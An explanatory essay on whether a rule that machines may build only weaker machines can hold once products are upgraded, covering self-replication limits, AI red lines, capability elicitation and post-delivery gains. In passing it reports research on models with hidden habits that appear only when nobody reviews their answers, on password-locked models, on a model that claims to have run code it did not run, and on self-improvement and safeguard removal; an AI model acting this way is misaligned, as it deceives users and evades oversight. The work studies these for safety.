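# Is a built AI or robot weaker than its builder? Capability at delivery and capability after upgrades

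## What does a rule that machines may build only weaker machines compare?

Under the proposed weaker-product rule, a machine may build only machines weaker than itself. The rule compares the builder, which is the machine that designs, trains or assembles another, with the product, which is the machine it makes. A machine's level is its place in the ranking people use to compare the two, and the product's level must be lower than the builder's.

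Builders in this sense include ordinary machine tools, which cut parts for other machines, and artificial intelligence (AI) models, which can write code that trains other models. The rule is meant to keep machines from building more machines without end. But a product can change after it is built. An owner can fit a robot with a better gripper or give a model more training, so a product that was weaker than its builder at delivery may equal it a month later. The rule therefore needs to specify when to compare the two, which it does not do as stated.

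### Why a line of ever weaker machines must end

If levels are whole numbers and 0 is the lowest, a level-5 machine may build only machines of level 4 or lower. A level-4 machine may build only machines of level 3 or lower, and so on down to level 0, where a machine may build nothing. A level-5 machine can therefore be followed by at most five generations of products, and a level-n machine by at most n. We can work out this limit without knowing how the machines work, because whole numbers can't keep falling forever without passing zero.

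The argument could fail if the product's level rises after inspection. Let B be the builder's level when it builds, D the product's level when an inspector checks it, and B′ the product's level when it builds something itself. The rule gives D ≤ B − 1. If the product's level has not risen since the inspection, then B′ ≤ D. It follows that B′ ≤ B − 1, so each builder is at least one level below the one before it.

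The weaker-product rule limits the number of generations in a line of machines, but not the total number of machines. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, describes a related scheme for machines that would copy themselves on the Moon, in which a counter drops by one with each generation. If every machine makes two offspring per generation and the parents keep reproducing, the population triples each time and reaches about 1.5 million in 13 generations. In Ellery's scheme, the parent's counter drops along with the offspring's. But under the weaker-product rule, building does not lower the builder's level, so a level-5 machine could keep building level-4 machines until it wore out. Preventing large numbers of machines would require a further limit.

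### What the argument assumes

The guarantee that the line of machines will end depends on levels being whole numbers. If levels could be fractions, a level-5 machine could build one at 4.5, which builds one at 4.25, which builds one at 4.125, and so on. Every machine would be weaker than its builder, yet the line would never end or drop below level 4. Test scores often come in fractions, so a regulator who ranked machines by score would have to add a minimum drop per generation and a floor.

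The rule also needs a single ranking of all machines, with no circles in it. *Approaches to limiting self-replication* (Sitaker, 2016), a set of personal notes, describes two types of robot, A and B. Type A is good at making type B, type B is good at making type A, and neither is good at making its own kind. Sitaker suggests this as a way to limit exponential growth, because growth would need both construction programs and both sets of materials in the same place. It does not limit the number of generations, however, because A can build B, which builds A, for as long as parts last. A single ranking stops this, because whichever type ranks lower may not build the other. If inspectors instead compared machines on a different task each time, they could find B weaker than A at one inspection and A weaker than B at the next.

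The rule also depends on who counts as the builder. Three level-3 machines working together may manage what no level-3 machine can do alone, so someone has to decide whether the group has a level of its own. If the group counts as level 5, it may build a level-4 machine, which is stronger than any of its members. Each new machine is then weaker than its builder only if the group, rather than each member, counts as the builder.

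The most important assumption is B′ ≤ D, that a product's level does not rise between its inspection and the moment it builds another machine. Careful drafting can largely settle the other assumptions, which concern how to draw up the ranking and apply it, but this one concerns what happens to a machine after inspection.

### How an upgrade keeps the line going

Suppose a level-5 machine builds a level-4 machine. An inspector tests the new machine and passes it because it is weaker than its builder. Its owner then upgrades it to level 5, and it builds another level-4 machine, which also passes. The line can continue forever if each new machine is upgraded to level 5 before it builds. The inspector makes no mistake, since every machine is weaker than its builder at handover.

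If B is one builder's level and B′ is the next builder's, the rule requires B′ ≤ B − 1. An upgrade of g levels changes this to B′ ≤ B − 1 + g. When g is 1, the upgrade offsets the required drop, so the next builder need not be weaker than the last.

A line of machines can continue indefinitely only if its supply of upgrades does not run out. If the upgrades along a line that starts at level n add up to G levels, the line ends after at most n + G generations. One upgrade of one level, for example, lets a line that starts at level 5 run for at most six generations. Repeated upgrades could be expensive for a robot that needs new motors each time. They may cost very little for software, since a change that raises one product by a level will usually raise an identical product in the next generation too.

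Living cells show both outcomes, and Ellery reviews them as a model for the counter. Human chromosomes end in protective caps called telomeres. In ordinary body cells, these lose 50 to 200 bases (the letters of DNA) at each division, and after roughly 50 divisions the cell stops dividing. Germline cells, which produce eggs and sperm, restore the lost length with an enzyme called telomerase, so their line can continue indefinitely. Most cancers also use telomerase, and Ellery warns that a machine with a faulty counter could similarly multiply without control. The parallel with levels is close but incomplete, because Ellery's counter records only how many generations remain. A machine at the end of its count may be as capable as its first ancestor in everything except reproduction.

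Upgrading AI models is ordinary practice. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which its developers set by training. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples or tasks. Scaffolding is software around a model that gives it memory, tools, plans or repeated attempts. Open weights are weights that a developer publishes, so anyone can run and retrain the model, and the inspector cannot list everyone who might upgrade it.

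One could try to close the gap by counting upgrades as building. A level-5 machine would then break the rule if it raised another machine to level 5, as would a level-4 machine that raised its own level. Human owners could still make either upgrade, because the rule binds only machines.

### Must machines build weaker machines?

The rule draws on an older idea that machines inevitably build machines weaker than themselves. The mathematician John von Neumann explained why this looks plausible in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture of September 1948. If automaton A can build automaton B, then A must in some way contain a complete description of B, along with the equipment to read the description and carry it out. A therefore seems to contain everything in B and more, so each act of building should lose some complexity. Yet organisms produce offspring as complex as themselves,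 and complexity has risen over long periods of evolution.

Von Neumann solved the puzzle of reproduction by separating a machine's description from its machinery. In his design, one unit builds whatever a set of instructions describes, another copies the instructions, and a control unit runs the two in order. With instructions for itself, this assembly builds a duplicate of its own machinery, copies the instructions, inserts the copy into the duplicate and releases the duplicate. The builder does not have to be larger than the product, because the instructions grow with whatever they describe. The design does not explain where a builder would get the instructions for a machine better than itself.

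The order of steps in this design matters for the weaker-product rule. For a short time the new machine has all its parts but no instructions, so it cannot reproduce and is clearly weaker than its parent. Once the copied instructions are in place, the two are equal. So even the founding example of machine reproduction includes a product that gains its full ability only after its parts are assembled.

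This led von Neumann to the idea of a threshold, which he returned to in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. Arthur Burks edited the lectures from a poor typescript after von Neumann's death, and they appeared in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). Von Neumann used "complication" to mean an object's "potentiality to do things", not how intricate it looks. He held that automata below some critical size can make only less complicated ones, while those above it can make others of equal or higher complexity, and that with the right arrangement the process can become "explosive". He guessed that the threshold lay in the millions of elementary parts, a crude measure of complexity, but said he had no good estimate and that nobody yet knew how to measure complication. The self-reproducing design is solid support for the claim that complexity need not fall.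 The location of the threshold was a guess, and he expected explosive growth above it but had not derived it.

The claim that machines can produce only machines less complex than themselves persisted after von Neumann's death. In 1980 a NASA study team examining whether factories could copy themselves reported the claim in *Theoretical Background*, its review of earlier thinking, and called it "necessary degeneracy". The usual illustration was that an assembly line can make an automobile, but no number of automobiles will ever make an assembly line. That is true, but automobiles aren't designed to build anything, so we can infer little from them about machines that are. The team also considered the objection that a machine would need a description of itself, containing a description of that description, and so on without end. Later designs had overcome this objection. For example, the computer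 scientist Richard Laing described a machine that builds a small analyser, which moves over the original part by part and reports what it finds. The team concluded that self-replicating machines involve no fundamental inconsistency. It was more reserved about improvement, and noted that von Neumann had said little about whether a line of machines could become successively better.

Necessary degeneracy is the claim that machines can build only weaker machines, while the weaker-product rule forbids them to build any other kind. If the claim were true of every machine, the rule would be pointless because no machine could break it. Some machines can build their equals or betters, so a defender of the rule cannot use the claim to support it. A regulator also cannot conclude that a product is weak because its builder was weaker or equal, and has to establish the product's level by some other means.

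### Is there such a rule anywhere?

The weaker-product rule appears to have no standard text. Sitaker's notes list four ways to limit replication (large size, a central transmitter that holds the construction program, steps that need a human hand, and the alternating types described above), but none requires a product to be weaker than its builder. The nearest published wording comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of scientists. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the announcement of the Beijing meeting, lists the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the attendees. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* proposes that AI systems should be unable to copy or improve themselves, or to create new systems "of similar or greater abilities", unless humans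 explicitly approve and help.

This line lets an AI system create weaker systems freely but requires human approval for anything else, so it is the weaker-product rule with a human override. It also covers self-improvement, which a rule about building alone would miss. But the wording leaves unclear how to rank abilities and whether "similar or greater" refers to the new system on its first day or after a year of additions.

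In contrast to this rule, AI companies now use their models to help build stronger successors. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

### Two possible comparisons

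The rule compares the builder's capability at the time of building with the product's capability, which can be defined in at least two ways. Delivered capability is what the product can do as handed over, with the tools, settings and safeguards it comes with. Potential capability is the best it can do after changes that stay within a stated budget of money, time, skill and access.

In the level-5 example, an inspector who ranks machines by delivered capability approves every product in the line, indefinitely. But an inspector who ranks them by potential capability, and whose budget covers the upgrade, rates the first product at level 5, equal to its builder, and so rejects it.

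## What does it mean to say that a delivered machine could become stronger?

Almost any machine could become stronger if its owner replaced enough of it. So we learn little from the claim that a product could one day match its builder unless we also know who would change it, how long they would have and how much they could spend. These assumptions make up the upgrade budget.

### Scoring a machine at a given budget

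Let C(m, B) be the best score that machine m can reach on a fixed set of tasks after a stated actor spends at most B changing it within a stated time. The machine's delivered capability is C(m, 0), and its potential capability is C(m, B) for a stated B greater than zero.

It matters who upgrades the machine, because people have different access to it. The developer of an AI model holds its weights and can retrain it. A customer who uses the model over the internet can usually change only the requests and the software around it, though tools and scaffolding alone can raise a score. The same $100,000 therefore buys them different changes. Time also matters, because as computing gets cheaper and people publish new methods, the best score that $100,000 could get from a product can rise even if nobody has changed the product.

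The cost of an upgrade has to include finding the right change as well as making it. Anyone who already knew better weights for a model could copy them in for almost nothing. If the search were free, one dollar would be enough to raise any model to the best score its design allows.

C(m, B) never falls as B grows, because anything an actor can do with $10,000 they can also do with $20,000 by leaving half of it unspent. C measures the best option within the budget, and the owner can always leave the machine alone. C therefore doesn't fall even though some spending can make a machine worse, such as fine-tuning a model on bad data.

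If the budget covers the best machine that anyone can buy or build, C is the same for a toaster as for a research robot, because either owner can throw the old machine away and install the new one. Machines therefore can't be ranked by potential unless a budget is specified. Allowing upgrades but forbidding replacement, instead of setting a budget, would require someone to decide when a robot with a new arm, a new computer and new software becomes a different robot. A budget makes that question less pressing, because it limits the change whether the owner calls it an upgrade or a replacement.

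### A ranking that reverses

Suppose a machine builds two others, P and Q, and the same actor could spend $100,000 on any of the three. The scores here are invented.

| Machine | Score at delivery | Score after $100,000 of work |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | 70 | 75 |
| Product P | 50 | 80 |
| Product Q | 60 | 62 |

P is the weakest machine at delivery and the strongest after the upgrade. An inspector who ranks machines by their capability at delivery would approve P, but one who allows for $100,000 of upgrades would reject it. Q is weaker than the builder both before and after upgrades, so both inspectors would approve it.

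An inspector can tell from Q's two scores that it stays weaker than the builder at every budget up to $100,000. Because C never falls, Q scores between 60 and 62 across that range, while the builder scores at least 70. From P's two scores, the inspector can tell only that it overtakes the builder somewhere in that range. If every dollar bought the same gain, P would pass Q at about $36,000, the builder's original score at about $67,000, and an equally upgraded builder at $80,000. But real gains may come in jumps, so the inspector couldn't rely on these estimates.

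We also have to choose an upgrade budget for the builder. Suppose $100,000 would raise another product, R, from 65 to 72, and the same amount would raise its builder from 70 to 75. If both get the money, R counts as weaker and passes. But R could then be upgraded to 72 before building its own machines, which would make it stronger than its builder was when it built R. The argument that each builder in the line must be weaker than the last would then fail. To keep that argument, the inspector has to compare the upgraded product with the builder as it was when it built the product.

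### The cost of catching up

We can also measure how much it would cost to raise a product to its builder's level. Let K(m, s) be the smallest budget at which machine m reaches score s. If the score rises evenly with spending, K(P, 70) is about $67,000. K(Q, 70) is more than $100,000, since Q reaches only 62 with that budget. For a machine that already scores 70 at delivery, K(m, 70) is zero.

This figure is useful when people disagree about the budget. A regulator worried about hobbyists and one worried about large companies could draw different conclusions from the same estimate of $67,000. It is easier to show that the cost is low than that it is high, because one successful upgrade for $67,000 proves that K is at most $67,000, while a hundred failed attempts don't rule out a cheaper method.

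The cost of catching up should also be compared with the cost of reaching the same level without the product. Suppose someone who owns neither P nor Q would have to spend $500,000 to get a machine that scores 70. Owning P would save that person about $433,000. If upgrading Q to 70 would cost $490,000, owning Q would save them only $10,000. Handing over Q would then do little to help anyone reach the builder's level, even though Q is stronger than P at delivery.

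### When the machine upgrades itself

A machine's self-reach is the best score it attains by changing itself without human help, within stated resources and time. In the notation above, the machine is its own actor. A human owner with the same resources could always leave the machine to work alone, so the owner's C is at least as high as the machine's self-reach, and any difference comes from what the owner adds.

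Self-modification can compound, because a stronger machine may be better at making the next improvement. Suppose P starts at 50 and gains 8 points in its first round of changes. If each later round adds half as much as the one before, P approaches 66 and never reaches the builder's 70. If each later round instead adds 70% as much, P passes 70 in the fourth round and approaches about 77.

If the first gain is g and each later gain is r times the one before, the total gain is g / (1 − r), as long as r is below 1. With g at 8, P eventually passes 70 if r is above 0.6. An inspector who watched only the first round would see a gain of 8 points whatever r was, so they couldn't tell whether P would pass 70.

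"Without human help" also needs a definition. A machine that downloads and runs another model's open weights has relied on the people who trained that model. A machine that can earn money can raise its own budget, and with enough money it could replace itself with something better. A usable figure for self-reach therefore needs stated limits on what the machine may spend and what it may obtain.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

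Two commercial products show how much the choice of actor can matter. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". Fable 5.1 is on general sale, and its safeguards block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards in those areas, and according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) only vetted people and organisations can access it directly.

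Newsbricks' *Anthropic Launches Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 Models* gives scores of 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) writes that Anthropic, in a footnote, attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that made Fable 5.1 lose points on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

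A safeguard can lower a score like this without changing the model. In the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the safeguards worked partly by switching models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when a query to Fable 5 touched on certain topics, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The capability delivered to a Fable 5 customer therefore depended on which model answered.

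Suppose Mythos 5.1 had built Fable 5.1 by copying its own weights and adding the stricter safeguards. The product's delivered score would be 55.8, below its builder's 60.9, so it would pass inspection. Anthropic could presumably raise it to 60.9 with very little effort by changing the safeguards back. A member of the public can't change them and would need a jailbreak, which is a way around the safeguards. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. So K(Fable 5.1, 60.9) is close to zero for Anthropic and unknown, perhaps very high, for a member of the public. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version, when it assessed the overall risk of the pair.

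### What a model would do if it "tried"

Fable 5.1 already seems to have the ability its safeguards hold back. An account by the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin, in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), supports this. Roughly, a model has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried", though a program need not want anything. Similarly, a sleeping pianist can play the piano because she would succeed if she woke up and tried.

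On this account, the model inside Fable 5.1 can do the blocked tasks if it would reliably succeed at them without the safeguards. The whole product cannot do them, because the safeguards intervene regardless of what the model would have done. So whether the machine has the ability depends on whether "the machine" means the model or the whole product the customer receives.

Fine-tuning is harder to classify, because it can bring out an ability a model already has or add a new one. Suppose a model answers arithmetic questions with jokes, and ten examples of plain answers are enough to make it answer correctly. It seems fair to say that the model could already do arithmetic and that the examples got it to use that ability. The same goes for password-locked models, which researchers train to perform well only when a prompt contains a password. Now suppose a model has never seen any Finnish and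 is then trained on a million pages of Finnish text. It could not have produced good Finnish beforehand, so the training supplied the ability.

For cases between these, we still have to decide how much fine-tuning counts as getting the model to try. If any amount counts, a model can already do everything that training could teach it. If none counts, a model that could do arithmetic after fine-tuning on ten examples can't do arithmetic, which seems wrong for a safety inspector's purposes. The word "reliably" raises a similar problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts is unreliable, but an owner with a program that recognises correct answers could run the model until it succeeds.

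### How much does training add?

One way to draw the line is to measure how much information the training puts in. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure in bits. Before the model trains on each example, they look at the probability p it gave to the correct answer, and charge −log₂ p bits. An answer that the model gave a probability of 1 costs nothing, an answer at one half costs 1 bit and an answer at one eighth costs 3 bits. With n training examples, excess description length (EDL) is:

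EDL = (total cost of the n training answers) − n × (average cost of a new answer after training)

The first term is large if the training answers were hard to predict when the model first encountered them. The second term removes whatever the finished model still can't predict, leaving the information from the training examples that helps the model with new ones.

Memorising answers does not by itself raise EDL, as an example with random answers shows. Suppose each question has eight possible answers and the correct one is chosen at random. A model might memorise the training answers, but it could do no better than a one-in-eight guess on new questions. Encoding the n training answers takes 3n bits, and encoding n new answers would also take 3n bits, so EDL is 0.

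Donoway and colleagues use toy models to show how EDL separates eliciting an ability from teaching one. In one of them, the model already has several rules for answering and only has to learn which one applies. Suppose it has eight rules, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and gives each an equal probability. If each rule leads to a different answer, the first example takes 3 bits to encode and identifies the right rule. Later examples take no more bits, so EDL stays at 3 bits however many follow.

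They model teaching with the coupon collector's problem, in which someone collects random coupons until they have the full set. Suppose a task consists of eight unrelated facts, each with eight possible answers, and the model must see a fact once to learn it. Each new fact provides 3 bits and each repeat provides none, so the full set provides 24 bits. If the facts arrive at random, the model needs 8 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8), or about 22, examples on average to see them all. Both models end with perfect scores, but the second needed eight times as much information.

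The two cases also look different early in training. The table gives EDL per example, assuming the first three examples of the teaching task are all different facts.

| Examples so far | Model that must find the right rule | Model that must learn eight facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 bits | 0.375 bits |
| 2 | 1.5 bits | 0.75 bits |
| 3 | 1 bit | 1.125 bits |

In the teaching case, EDL per example starts low because one fact out of eight barely helps with new questions. After one example, seven out of eight new questions still take 3 bits each, so the average is 2.625 and EDL is 3 − 2.625 = 0.375. Donoway and colleagues expect the same difference in real models. EDL per example should fall from the start when training elicits an ability, but may rise first when training teaches one.

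Their toy models are deliberately simple, so the experiments matter more. The companion paper, *Bits That Count*, reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching for comparable performance, and that a single example is sometimes enough. The experiments covered several model families and tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. In a preview of the results, Donoway and colleagues describe first teaching models a skill such as multiplication, then measuring how they learned a related task. The earlier teaching cut the information needed for the later task by a factor of about 10 to 100, and the later learning followed the pattern of elicitation instead of teaching.

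This result makes it hard to divide the credit between product and upgrader. A builder could teach its product most of a skill and stop just before the skill shows up in tests. The product would score badly at delivery, and a few examples would later unlock the rest. If we measured EDL after delivery, we would attribute the skill to the product, but measuring from the start of the product's training would show that the builder had taught it.

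EDL has other limits. It depends on the training method, so two people who train the same model differently can get different values. It covers training on correct answers but not yet reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes those that earn high rewards more likely. It is also measured in bits, which don't convert to dollars at a fixed rate.

### How few changes are enough?

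According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap between a model before and after full fine-tuning. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters closes 95% of it. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 100 would be one in every 80 million of them.

Suppose P's whole rise from 50 to 80 came from full fine-tuning. Half of that gain would take P to 65, still below the builder's 70, and 95% of it would take P to 78.5. So an inspector who measured an upgrade by the share of the machine it changed would treat P's overtaking of its builder as a trivial adjustment. But the number of parameters doesn't measure the work involved either, because someone still has to train the model on suitable examples to find the right values for those 100 numbers.

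How easily a model learns something may also indicate what was already in it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of a small language model one hidden bad habit each, such as failing to warn users about obvious risks. The habit appeared only when the model's instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. Each copy had a control without the habit. Ten kinds of attack, each tested with 100 responses per model, brought out the habit as often in the controls as in the models that had it.

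The researchers then trained all ten models on examples that openly showed the bad habits, but let the training change only 5% of the parameters. Afterwards, every model that already had the habit showed it more strongly than its control. The result depended on how many parameters the training could change. With too few, neither model learned anything, and with too many, both learned the habit and the difference between them shrank.

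Kane and colleagues found a similar pattern in a publicly released model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run. Training 5% of the available parameters on examples of this behaviour produced 64% of the effect of training all of them. For two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in the model, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, it produced none of the effect. But in all these experiments, the models could already produce the behaviours and differed in how often they did so. The experiments don't establish that the same test would separate a model that can do advanced chemistry from one that can't. They also need another model or another behaviour as a control, and an inspector may not have a good one.

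### Eliciting an ability and creating one

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) distinguishes eliciting a capability from creating one by what the model could produce before the upgrade. The paper calls this the model's accessible support, meaning the set of behaviours it can produce in practice with finite resources such as attempts and search. An upgrade elicits a capability if it makes behaviours in this set more likely, and creates one if it adds behaviours to the set.

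They support the distinction with an equation from physics, where systems settle into a balance between low energy and disorder. Many training methods balance two aims in a similar way, by rewarding good answers and penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The ideal result of this balance is:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. The symbol ∝ means that the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1.

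Suppose a correct answer has a probability of 0.001 and earns a reward of 1, while a common wrong answer has a probability of 0.5 and earns 0. The wrong answer is initially 500 times as likely as the correct one. With β at 0.2, training multiplies the correct answer's probability relative to the wrong one by e⁵, or about 148, so the wrong answer is still about three times as likely. With β at 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the correct answer becomes about 44 times as likely as the wrong one. On a test that allows one attempt, the model's ability would appear to jump suddenly, even though it could already produce the correct answer about once in a thousand attempts before training.

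Multiplication can't rescue an answer whose old probability was zero. Language models rarely give any sequence of words a probability of exactly zero, however, so Li and Liu use practical reach and divide upgrades into four situations:

- The model already produces the behaviour regularly, and training makes it more consistent. Following instructions and keeping to a format are often like this.
- The behaviour is rare but appears if the model has many attempts, and training makes it common.
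- The behaviour depends on a chain of unlikely steps that ordinary attempts almost never complete. The upgrader needs to add something, such as a search procedure, a tool or a program that checks each step.
- The behaviour is out of reach altogether, and the model needs new information or a different design.

Li and Liu count the first two as elicitation and treat the others as a progression towards creation. Their position paper reports no new experiments and offers no single way to measure accessible support, which they acknowledge depends on the computing budget. A behaviour that appears once in a million attempts is within reach of a company that can run a billion attempts, but not of a user who can run only a hundred. So the line between revealing an ability and adding one depends on the budget, as C(m, B) does.

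### Can reinforcement learning extend what a model can do?

This distinction bears on a dispute about reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve models' mathematics and programming. Some researchers hold that it creates new capabilities. Checking a solution is often easier than writing a perfect one, so a model rewarded for correct solutions might discover strategies that no human showed it. Others hold that it mostly makes a model do more reliably what it could already do occasionally.

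A higher score after training could mean that the model gained a new ability or that it became more reliable at something it could already do. To tell the difference, Li and Liu suggest giving the original model many more attempts. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a thousand attempts. Training that raises its success rate to 90% has made an existing ability reliable. If the original model still fails after as many attempts as is practical, there is stronger evidence that training added a new ability.

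*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly sorts tasks by a model's chance of success. If the chance is below a tiny threshold, the task counts as impossible for the model in practice. If it is above a higher threshold, the model can do the task reliably. Between the two thresholds, results vary and the model is still learning. Anyone applying this to real models has to choose the thresholds, and a different choice can reclassify a new skill as an improvement in an old one. For example, if a model succeeds once in a million attempts, the task is impossible under a threshold of one in 100,000 but not under one in 10 million.

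The strongest case that training can create a capability comes from long tasks. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the model gets each right one time in ten. It would complete the whole proof once in 10 billion attempts on average. If a program checks each step and keeps the correct ones, the model needs only about ten attempts per step, or 100 in total. If reinforcement learning then rewards the completed proofs, the model may learn to write them without the checker. Before training, it could have produced any single step, but it would almost never have produced the whole proof.

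Li and Liu accept that reinforcement learning can help create capabilities in this way, but they credit the result to the whole system, including the checker and the search, rather than to the rewards alone. This seems to describe the mechanism correctly. The distinction matters less for upgrades than it may appear to, because an upgrader who uses reinforcement learning can often add a checker too, and the product's owner gets both as one upgrade at one price.

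### What belongs to the product, and what to the upgrader?

The criteria can give different answers about the same gain.

| Criterion | Credit to the product | Credit to the upgrader |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered capability, C(m, 0) | What it scores at handover | Every later gain |
| Potential capability, C(m, B) | Every gain that costs at most B | Gains that cost more than B |
| Harding and Sharadin | What it would reliably do if it "tried" | What it could not have done by trying |
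| Excess description length | Gains that need few bits of training | Gains that need many bits |
| Li and Liu | Behaviours it could already produce in practice | Behaviours that only new search, tools or information bring within reach |

If a model answers arithmetic questions correctly after ten examples, most of the credit belongs to the product under every criterion except delivered capability. The same is true of the model inside Fable 5.1, although excess description length does not apply there because Anthropic can relax the safeguards without training the model.

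These definitions give different results when a language model's owner connects it to a free chess program and it can then play excellent chess. Li and Liu would credit the upgrader, because the ability came from a tool. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the combination can play well but the language model alone still can't. Yet the whole gain counts towards the product's potential capability, because the upgrade costs almost nothing. The reverse can happen when an ability is present in a model but takes $1 million of searching to bring out. Li and Liu could call this elicitation for an actor with enough money, but the ability would not count towards the model's potential capability at a budget of $100,000.

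To judge whether P could overtake its builder for $100,000, an inspector doesn't need to know where the extra 30 points would come from, but knowing may help predict the price. Donoway and colleagues point out that people with few resources may be able to elicit a latent ability, while teaching a new one faces a higher and more predictable barrier. That barrier is lower when someone else has already done the expensive work. If a stronger model's weights are free to download, an owner can add abilities the product never had and pay only to run the model.

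## How much can an AI model gain after delivery?

P, Q and R are imaginary machines, but researchers have measured many such gains in real AI models. The owner of a delivered model can retrain it, connect it to tools, write new software around it or let it compute for longer. The owner can also give it data that its developer never had, combine it with other models or have it rewrite its own code.

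### Measuring an upgrade in training compute

Researchers usually test different upgrades on different tasks, which makes the gains hard to compare. Ten more points in mathematics may be harder to achieve than ten more in translation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). An upgrade's CEG is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to raise the score by the same amount.

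Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation C gets a certain score with the upgrade. If a model without the upgrade would need an estimated amount C′ to get the same score, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is C′/C.

Toolformer is a language model that can call a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Its training took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations. GPT-3, a much larger model from OpenAI, took about 3.1 × 10²³, or about 20 times as many. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on questions of fact and arithmetic, so its compute-equivalent gain (CEG) on those tests is more than 20. It showed no significant improvement on translation, even though it had a translation tool.

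Davidson and colleagues calculated the gains from published results and ran no new experiments. Most of the upgrades they studied had a CEG above 5, and some had a CEG above 20.

| Upgrade | CEG | Extra training, as a share of the original | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts and arithmetic | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step before answering | About 9 on several tests | None | Up to 10 times |
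| Choosing the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Exploring and testing several approaches (the LATS agent) | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
| Training on cleaned scientific papers (Minerva) | About 5 on easier tests, over 67 on harder ones | About 10% | Unchanged |

Suppose a builder's training took ten times as much computation as its product's. An upgrade with a CEG of 20 would probably make the product better than its builder at the tasks in question, as long as nobody upgraded the builder too.

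The CEG can be misleadingly large when extra training does little for a task. For some estimates, Davidson and colleagues assume that each tenfold increase in training adds the same number of points, s. An upgrade that adds g points then has a CEG of 10^(g/s). On one question-answering test, they estimate that a tenfold increase added 15 points and an agent program added 39, so the program's CEG was 10^(39/15), or about 400. If the tenfold increase had added only 5 points, the same program would have had a CEG of about 63 million. One of their estimates for mathematics reached 1.2 million, and they call some of these figures "implausibly high".

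The estimated gain also depends on which models are compared. The gain of 9 for step-by-step reasoning came from comparing sizes of Google's PaLM model. Google had trained the largest version too little for its size, which made extra computation look less useful than it was. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they repeated the estimate with more recent models.

### What METR could add to GPT-4

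In March 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, compared OpenAI's work on GPT-4 before release with what METR could add afterwards. It used 195 tasks, including building simple web services, repairing faulty servers and answering difficult science questions.

OpenAI trained GPT-4 to predict text, then trained it further to follow instructions. METR gave the raw model a simple program for running commands, and it completed 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 release, which had the further training, completed 30% with the same program. METR gained about as much by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent.

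METR then rewrote the instructions and added tools for browsing and editing files. It also trained another copy of the model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose to 38%, but each figure had a margin of error of 6 points, and the increase was not statistically significant.

Most of the improvement was already in the product customers received. Someone who stole the raw model would start at 5% and have far more to gain. How much an upgrade adds therefore depends partly on how much of the work the developer has already done.

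METR expected substantial room for improvement beyond 38%. It had no direct access to the weights and left several obvious techniques untried. It also spent only a day or two on the raw model, so 5% may understate what that model could do. Scaffolding does not always help. Two popular open-source agent programs, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple program with the same model.

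### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so anyone without a copy of them can fine-tune the model only in ways the developer allows. METR, for example, could fine-tune GPT-4 only through an OpenAI service that limited the choice of methods.

Davidson and colleagues found that the computation for an upgrade usually costs less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. At their estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4, those shares come to $500,000 and $5,000. These figures exclude labour, which can cost more than the computation. In one project, people labelled 800,000 steps of mathematical reasoning, which would take over 1,000 hours even at five seconds a label.

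Fine-tuning can greatly improve one ability while barely changing others. OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 on examples of people following instructions and on people's preferences between answers. Davidson and colleagues estimate a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of more than 3,900 for how often human judges preferred its answers, but they consider this figure too optimistic because the training targeted what the judges were rating. Many standard language tests showed little or no improvement.

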